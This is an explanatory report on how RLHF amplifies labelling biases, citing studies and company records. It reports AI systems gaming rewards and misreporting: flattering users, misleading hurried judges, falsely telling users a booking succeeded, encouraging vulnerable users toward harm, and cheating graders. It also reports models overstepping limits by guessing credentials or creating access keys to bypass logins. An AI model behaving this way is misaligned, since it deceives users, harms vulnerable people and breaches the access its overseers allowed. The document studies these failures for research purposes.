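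The two sides are compatible, but they differ in whether they assume that people compared the kind of answers the policy would write. Gölz and colleagues noted that their exponential example needed comparison data very unlike the reference policy, and they left open what happens when the two match. Engineers have some control over how closely they match. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from the models OpenAI was training, which keeps the mismatch small. Engineers who reuse comparisons of another company's chatbot have less reason to expect a match.

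The defence also leaves in place the loss that only different data can reduce. "Decent" means close to the best that any method could guarantee from the same labels, and at $\eta = 10$ that guarantee is only a fifth of the best average utility.

### Finding the groups behind the labels

If labellers belong to distinct groups, engineers could fit a reward for each group, but they would first have to find the groups. Raheja and Pochhi report Qin and others' finding that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden groups of labellers, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

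Two groups can produce the same anonymous comparisons even when we would choose different answers for them. For example, in one town, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another town, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both towns, so we couldn't tell the towns apart even with unlimited anonymous comparisons. But if we wanted an answer that nobody ranks last, we would pick everyone's second choice, which is B in the first town and A in the second.

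Asking people to pick the best of three separates the towns, because nobody picks B in the first and nobody picks A in the second. Asking each person for two comparisons also works, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first town, but C to B in the second. The impossibility therefore applies to comparisons that engineers cannot link to a person. The general results about such data need extra assumptions, for example that people's values are weighted sums of known features.

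Some projects already collect such data, as OpenAI did with its rankings for InstructGPT. Halpern and colleagues note that engineers often split rankings like these into pairs before fitting a reward. If they also discard the record of which pairs came from the same ranking, they lose the information that could reveal the groups.

If engineers did find groups, Halpern and colleagues mention that they could show a user several answers, choose the reward that best matches the user's stated preferences, or sample from the groups' policies in proportion to group size. For the poster, the last option would pick blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Adapting to each user avoids this random choice, but it can narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

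Even complete rankings would not show whether red or blue has the higher average value. They would identify the two groups exactly, but they would not record how much the three people who prefer blue would mind getting red. The labels about the Pell Grant have the same limitation.

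## How training turns labelling errors into behaviour

Many labelling errors are small. In the earlier example of stressed labellers, the fitted reward gap changed by only about 0.1. But training a policy on the fitted reward can turn a small, consistent gap into a large change in behaviour. The size of that change depends on how hard engineers optimise.

### How fast a trait spreads

Take one prompt, and write $t = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation. The earlier formula for the best KL-penalised policy then becomes

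$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

At $t=0$ the policy is the reference policy. As $t$ grows, each answer's log-probability changes at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]$, because the derivative of $\log Z_t$ is the policy's average reward. Answers that score above the current average therefore become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ is the share of answers with the trait. Adding up the changes in probability gives

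$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \mathbb{E}_t[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_t[g]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r).$$

The trait therefore spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward. If a share $p$ of answers has the trait and they score $\Delta$ higher on average than the others, the covariance is $p(1-p)\Delta$. The rate is the same whether the trait causes the higher reward or merely accompanies it.

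Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot she thinks her landlord can evict her by text message, which is false where she lives. The chatbot can agree or correct her, and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time. Many labellers don't know the law, so on the merits only 52% would choose the correction. A slight preference for agreeable answers moves another 5% of labellers to agreement, which then wins 53% of comparisons. This raises the fitted reward gap in favour of agreement from −0.08 to 0.12.

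| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Agreement after training, without the bias | With the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 99% |

With the bias, agreement initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.019, which explains the rise from 20% to 22% in the top row. With weaker penalties, the same five-point error in the labels determines whether the chatbot nearly always corrects the tenant or nearly always misleads her.

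A reference policy that almost never agrees gives some protection, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. If it agreed 0.1% of the time, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that rate to only 0.3%, but training at $\beta = 0.02$ would raise it to 29%.

The example gives all agreeing answers the same reward. When their rewards vary, stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 5. Corrections score higher on average, and weak optimisation ($\beta = 1$) reduces agreement from 20% to 19%. Under stronger optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$), the few answers that score 5 become common enough to raise agreement to 88%, so an engineer who tested only $\beta = 1$ would wrongly conclude that optimisation reduces agreement.

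### When labels lead to sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this kind of analysis to explain *sycophancy*, or agreement with the user at the expense of truth. They express the total change in a trait as the covariance between the trait and $e^{t\,r}$ under the reference policy. They then ask what must be true of the labels for training to increase agreement with false beliefs.

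Their condition concerns *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. It uses the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing answer, averaged over the mixed pairs that the reference policy would produce. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. When it is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

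Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections even when their average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose one correction in ten beats any agreeing answer 99% of the time, while agreeing answers beat the other nine corrections 60% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement rarer.

If the formula is wrong, the condition can fail, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still has the predicted effect. For example, if all choice rates and predictions for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by one percentage point on average, average log-odds above 0.11 are enough. In the eviction example, 53% support for agreement gives log-odds of 0.12.

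This bias favours whatever the user believes. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users would not cancel it, because labellers could favour agreement with both.

Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Giving labellers the facts should help if they share the mistake, but may not if they are trying to be kind. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared mistakes matter more when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, as happens on Chatbot Arena and whenever companies train on users' reactions.

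Experiments on real users suggest that the bias is common when people ask about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom talked to a sycophantic chatbot about their own conflicts. Participants rated sycophantic answers as more trustworthy and were more willing to return for similar advice (Stanford, 2026). They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. Training on such ratings would reward sycophancy, though the experiments involved no training.

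### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief from the user, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it.

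Answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

The researchers then checked whether this tilt predicts behaviour. They had a chatbot draft several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more drafts, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The test is modest because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to pick the answers, but it does show that a tilt measured on answers written for that purpose carries over to answers that another model writes freely. They also found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the corresponding model before RLHF.

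On most prompts, these rewards favoured the truth, so optimising them should make a chatbot more willing to correct people. But a chatbot can get better at correcting most mistakes and worse at correcting a large minority, and an average over all prompts could hide this.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, as measured by KL divergence, among those that agree with the false belief no more often than the reference policy. The solution is to subtract

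$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}\right\},$$

where the averages are over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting answers. In the eviction example, the penalty is 0.12, exactly the gap that the biased labels produced. Agreement then stays at 20%, and the relative odds of any two agreeing answers are the same as without the penalty.

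The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but does not reproduce the result of training on unbiased labels, which would have reduced agreement to 10% at $\beta = 0.1$.

Penalising agreement with false beliefs also requires a program that detects agreement and identifies which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against an unreliable detector may exploit its mistakes. For example, an answer might avoid saying that the landlord can evict the tenant, but imply it by telling her how to pack. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, they suggest using one for all prompts with false beliefs, which guarantees only that sycophancy does not rise on average.

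They did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Their theory also assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can fit any scores, and training that reaches the optimum.

### Goodbyes on Meta's chatbot

A live test at Meta shows amplification with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They added its score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, then showed different versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

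| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users tend to give hearts when a conversation ends well. The goodbyes didn't cause users' satisfaction, but their covariance with hearts was still positive. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

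This result came from a biased signal, because hearts measured the mood at the end of a conversation rather than the quality of each message. The researchers did not need to deceive users, who had seen the messages and could take as long as they liked to react. Giving users more time or information would not have helped. Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight on hearts, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

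### Judges with three minutes

Labellers can also reward a bad answer because they lack the information or time to recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes such errors more common. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems.

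For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

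The researchers trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
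|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. After training on judgments of arguments, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

The judges used the full three minutes on stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazier. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people much less often.

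### What the replication found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the story task was nearly impossible to learn. The program cut each story so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

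They first reproduced the original result without the human judges, using the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a fall from about 52% to 50% in the original.

The missing text was only part of the explanation. When Chandna and colleagues removed that text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study or the other version of the story task. For the programming task, they only checked the data and found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

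According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited information by design, because real judges often can't check a long text. That fairly describes some labelling work, but it changes what the experiment is evidence for. In the story task, the people whose judgments of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so missing information, rather than haste, caused the problem in training. Supplying that information would be the natural remedy. Limited time affected only the people who judged the results.

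The programming result fits the limited-time explanation better, because its reward imitated the few simple tests people write in a hurry. Longer checks or automatic tests should help there. The human results still show that a policy trained to satisfy a poorly informed judge can also mislead people who have the text but little time to read it. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the judge has enough information for the task.

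### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect for free. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings from other language models playing the users. Over several rounds, training made highly rated conversations more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

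In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users gave bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error, so after training it often told them the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which behaviour looks better than it is to someone who sees only part of it. Lying was rewarded because users lacked information, and showing them the error would have removed that reward.

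In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. They saw the whole answer, so the high ratings came from biased judgment, and more information about what the chatbot did would not have changed them. In a third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot after enjoying it but before any harm appeared, so they lacked information about the consequences.

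Williams and colleagues then changed the temptation setting so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users while giving the others sensible advice. The other 98% did not protect them because the covariance formula applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt described the user's character. If encouragement scores 1 higher than good advice with the vulnerable 2% and 1 lower with everyone else, training at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of encouragement by about 22,000 for the vulnerable users and divides them by the same amount for the rest. Ratings from paid labellers carry less of this risk, because the prompt usually contains no information about the labeller.

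The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false success, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

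The experiment involved no real people, so it cannot show how often users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. Meta's researchers did use real reactions, and they found a more cheerful tone and needless goodbyes. But they also trained for safety and were not looking for harm aimed at a few users.

### Asking for judgments after the consequences

If people reward bad advice because they can't foresee where it leads, engineers could ask for their judgment later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that can see product features that the customer can't. Under ordinary feedback, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. If the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, an answer that falsely promises 8K can score well, because the rating depends on the customer's prediction about the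 product, which the chatbot has influenced.

In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result before anyone rates the conversation. The customer buys the television, learns that it lacks 8K, and only then gives a rating. The features the simulation reveals do not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating them. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

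They trained chatbots both ways, using a language model as the customer. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later measured how training with immediate feedback changed what models said about the cheapest product. When that product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

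These increases multiply the odds by about 16 and 21. With a penalty strength of 0.1, reward gaps of about 0.3 would be enough to produce them. A gap of that size means customers choose the false claim only 57% of the time, and a customer who can't check the claim could easily have such a slight preference.

Liang and colleagues tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each participant needed a product that met a certain requirement. They read the chatbot's answers, chose whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement and could return it, and everyone rated the service again. The benefit score was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

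| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings only at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, even though the first chatbot's customers would on average have been better off buying nothing.

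The cause in this experiment was missing information, which hindsight supplies. Hindsight would also help with the false bookings, but it is less likely to cure sycophancy that comes from biased judgment. For example, if a chatbot assures someone that they were right in a quarrel and the friendship then ends, they may blame the other person and still rate the advice highly.

The shop was also an easy case, because a table of features was enough to determine whether the customer had chosen well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. When the result depends on chance, it also becomes hidden context, because the reward model isn't given it. Suppose a cheap heater works well for 90% of buyers and starts a fire for the rest. If each labeller sees one simulated result, 90% of them will prefer the advice to buy it over the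 advice to buy a safer, more expensive one. The reward model will then learn to score the advice to buy the dangerous heater 2.2 higher, however bad the fires are.

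## What the records of deployed systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, simulations and purpose-built experiments. Companies have also published some records of how they trained deployed systems. The companies chose what to include, and the records are patchy, but they give some idea of how far the four premises have held in practice.

### How much InstructGPT's labellers agreed

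InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second set of labellers, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so labellers did not need to pass the test to agree this often.

To test whether a reward model would work for new people, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the groups wanted similar things, but it would also be small if people differed in the same way within every group. If 16% of the labellers in each group always chose the long summary, as in the earlier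 example, a reward model trained on four groups would do just as well on the fifth and still be wrong about that 16% in every group.

It is also hard to tell whether 72.4% is a good score, because the best possible score depends on how disagreement was spread across the comparisons. If every comparison was equally difficult, with about 84% of labellers choosing the more popular answer, labellers would agree with each other about 73% of the time and a perfect predictor would be right about 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on about 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree about 73% of the time, but no predictor could be right more often than about 73%. The reward model could therefore have been almost perfect or more than 11 points below the best possible score.

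The labellers' task also gave reason to doubt the third and fourth premises. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what users wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user might have meant something else. OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, even if a request was potentially harmful, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Early in the project, OpenAI also asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text.

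### Why Meta trained two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using more than a million comparisons it had collected from human labellers. Each labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, picked one, and rated how much better it was. Some comparisons followed guidelines for helpfulness and others for safety, so detailed instructions for making a bomb could win under the helpfulness guidelines and lose under the safety ones.

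Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict. It also reasoned that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as rank the answers, which might make the task harder. This is close to what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, but Meta's paper came out in July 2023, some months before theirs. As evidence of the conflict, Meta cited Anthropic's experiments from 2022.

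The separation was only partial. After trying different mixtures, Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety labels, and the safety model on a mix containing about 10% helpfulness labels. The helpfulness labels particularly improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. The table shows how often each reward model picked the same answer as the labeller.

| Labeller's rating of the preferred answer | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
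|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The helpfulness model also got 62.8% of the safety pairs right, almost as many as the safety model did. The safety model got only 56.2% of the helpfulness pairs right. These figures compare the two specialised models only with each other, not with a single model trained on all the data, so they do not show how much Meta gained by training separate models.

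Meta argues that accuracy matters most on pairs that differ clearly, which is reasonable for avoiding terrible answers. But a small, consistent error on close pairs can still change behaviour a great deal, because optimisation amplifies it.

Meta's engineers also used the labellers' ratings of how much better an answer was. They changed the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big),$$

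where the margin $m$ is large for "significantly better" and small for "negligibly better". With a margin of 1, a gap of 1 between the two scores incurs the same loss as a gap of 0 would under the usual formula, so training pushes the scores further apart. This improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on clearly different pairs. It also supplied some of the information about strength of preference that a single pick lacks.

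Meta excluded from its safety data every comparison in which the labeller preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. This made the labels look more consistent than people may be. Meta may well have been right to want a chatbot that never learns from such choices, but nobody could tell from the remaining data how many people disagreed with the guidelines.

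### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

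OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, without enough thought for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about the training. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but does not explain what that signal was.

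OpenAI's two accounts don't make clear how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before this update. In the first, it describes the ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it describes a reward based on them as new. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A small calculation shows how changes that individually leave honest answers well ahead can together make flattery more common than honesty. Suppose the old reward scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. If the reference policy flatters half the time and the penalty strength is 0.1, the trained policy flatters 5% of the time with none of the changes, 14% with one, 35% with two and 65% with all three.

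A test for sycophancy would have detected even the rise from 5% to 14%, but OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

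The trial with users was a poor check on this reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers were the only check that didn't depend on what users liked or on questions someone had thought to ask in advance.

OpenAI announced changes mainly to its testing. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers look good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers. In training, it said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on users' ratings.

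### Which premise failed

OpenAI's diagnosis bears most directly on the second premise, that people's choices reflect their reward in the assumed way. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a user may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer when a correction would have served them better.

The first account suggests a related but different problem, which is that users give short-term ratings before they know how the advice turned out. In the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers likewise rated a misleading chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought. GPT-4o's users could read the whole answer, so the fourth premise held in its narrow form, but they couldn't see the consequences. Asking for ratings later should help if this was the main problem, but later ratings might be just as favourable if people simply enjoy agreement.

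Another possibility is that the ratings were accurate and many users wanted a more flattering chatbot. In that case, the reward model would have learned what people wanted, and OpenAI would have rejected it for other reasons. The trial results fit this explanation. The reaction after the full release fits it less well, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided to act, but the people who complained may not have been the people who pressed thumbs-up. OpenAI itself observed that one default personality cannot suit all of its 500 million weekly users, which is a problem for the third premise.

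The way OpenAI combined its rewards may also have contributed more to the failure than any single source of labels. A mildly biased signal does little harm unless it is weighted heavily, and OpenAI has not published the weights it chose. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, would separate most of these explanations. Neither account reports such an experiment, and OpenAI called its assessment an early one. The case is good evidence that optimising a mixture of rewards can produce widespread sycophancy in a released system, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

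### Where rewards come from in 2026

Human comparisons still contribute to new models, though how much is unclear. In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) states that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic released the next version in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in its training summary. Google used human-preference data in training its Gemma 4 models.

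Developers now use other sources of reward alongside these comparisons. Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and using computers through a graphical interface. The grader can be another language model or a fixed program. Anthropic also aims its later training at the values in a written constitution. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI says its rewards are meant to measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written Model Spec and liked by users. In September 2026, OpenAI attributed part of GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment to changes in its "grading during reinforcement learning". Liu and colleagues treat AI feedback and automatically checkable rewards as extensions of RLHF.

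None of these descriptions gives the share of the reward that comes from people. A company could use human comparisons for most conversational training and hardly at all for coding, or it could use them mainly to train an AI grader that supplies nearly all the labels. The theorems about human choice would matter a great deal in the first case and indirectly in the second, where errors in people's labels could pass into the grader.

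### What the replacements change

A program that checks whether code passes its tests needs no model of how people choose, and it applies the same standard to every answer. The second and third premises therefore no longer matter much for tasks like this. But the program tests only what its designer thought to check, so a version of the fourth premise still matters.

In Anthropic's computer-use training, a small fraction of the tasks began at a login screen, and the prompt did not contain the right username and password. Training rewarded attempts in which the model guessed common credentials, such as "admin" and "admin123", or even created new access keys to get past the login. If one guess in twenty succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while telling the user that the password is missing earns 0, training with a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply the odds of guessing by about 1,100.

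Anthropic then tested its models in computer environments that did not have this flaw during training. All its production models tried to guess credentials in every task, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds about 20% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had spread beyond the flawed tasks. That is plausible, but language models may also tend to guess credentials when a login screen blocks a task, even without training on the flawed tasks. A comparison with a model that had never trained on them would help distinguish the two explanations.

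An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such shortcuts or made them easy to find. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training. It had checked new environments before using them, but the older models it used for the checks were not capable enough to find the shortcuts. It also had not rechecked old environments when its methods improved. A check on an automatic reward can therefore go out of date as models get better.

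An AI grader is a labeller, so all four premises apply to it in some form. The contents of the grader's prompt, the order of the answers and the choice of model can all be hidden context. For example, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Anthropic reports this as a test result and does not say that Mythos 5.1 graded training data. If a grader with this tendency did grade training data, an answer's reward would depend partly on its supposed author.

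AI graders make some of the problems easier to study. An engineer can keep the entire prompt, swap the order of the answers, and ask for a judgment on the same pair a hundred times. The repeated judgments give the choice rates that most human datasets lack, but these rates measure how much the grader's output varies from run to run. If a grader picks the short lease summary in 73 of 100 runs, that does not show that 73% of tenants prefer it, or that anyone prefers it only slightly.

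The grader may also lack information it needs. If it is given only a chatbot's final message, it can't verify that the chatbot booked the ticket it claims to have booked. The full record of the chatbot's actions would help, provided the grader can follow what may be thousands of steps.

A model may also reason about the grader during training. Anthropic looked for transcripts in which the model wrote about how its work would be graded, although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. At the start of reinforcement learning, this happened in most of the longer coding episodes. By the end of training, it happened in about 5% of episodes meant to teach honesty and other aligned behaviour. Anthropic thinks that most of these cases did not involve gaming the grader. In its coding environments, the model cheated successfully in about 0.06% of episodes, down from between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier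 models. The standard analysis of RLHF does not account for this kind of reasoning, because it treats the reward as a fixed function that training gradually finds the best response to.

Written principles move the third premise from the labellers to the people who write the principles. Users can read a constitution and object to it, which they can't do with labellers' anonymous choices. Someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict, and the people or AI graders who apply the principles must interpret them. Rubrics, which break a judgment into a list of specific points, leave less to interpretation but can omit something important. If a rubric for lease summaries gives a point each for the rent, the deposit and the notice period, a summary can get full marks while leaving out a ruinous clause. InstructGPT's labellers also followed detailed written instructions, so written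 principles are less new than they may seem.

### Whether theory predicted or changed any of this

Reward-learning researchers sometimes cite failures like GPT-4o's as support for their concerns. It matters whether they predicted the failure or can explain it only in hindsight, and whether the prediction or explanation has influenced what companies do.

Williams and colleagues came closest to predicting the GPT-4o failure in a 2024 experiment, where training on simulated users' ratings caused harm that standard sycophancy tests often missed. But their result was experimental, not a theorem, and their model singled out a few vulnerable users, whereas GPT-4o's flattery was widespread. Shapira and colleagues' analysis fits the case well, but they published it in 2026. A theorist with that analysis in April 2025 could have said that sycophancy would rise if the combined reward favoured agreement,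 but only OpenAI had the data to check whether it did. OpenAI's staff already knew of the risk, having discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

For Llama 2, Meta separated its labels by guideline, recorded how strong preferences were, and collected new comparisons each week from the latest version of its model. It kept collecting comparisons because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy starts to write different kinds of answers. Oko and colleagues later proved a theorem about this kind of mismatch, which gives a precise reason for a practice that Meta had already adopted because it worked.

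There is little evidence that the theoretical work influenced the companies. OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-4o do not cite any of it, and neither does Anthropic's description of its training or its computer-use problems. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight resembles the idea behind training on hindsight, and its sycophancy tests resemble what Shapira and colleagues would recommend, but OpenAI presents both as lessons from the GPT-4o incident. Anthropic found its login problem by monitoring a training run and reading transcripts. Meta's researchers noticed the surplus of goodbyes by comparing live versions of a chatbot.

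A lack of citations is only weak evidence that the theory did not influence companies, because product announcements rarely cite research and laboratory staff read the same papers as everyone else. Companies may also have used some of these results without saying so publicly. In the public record, though, the clearest influence is that of the laboratories on the theorists, who used Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, OpenAI's training method and publicly released reward models in their work.

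### Whether the theorems apply to large networks

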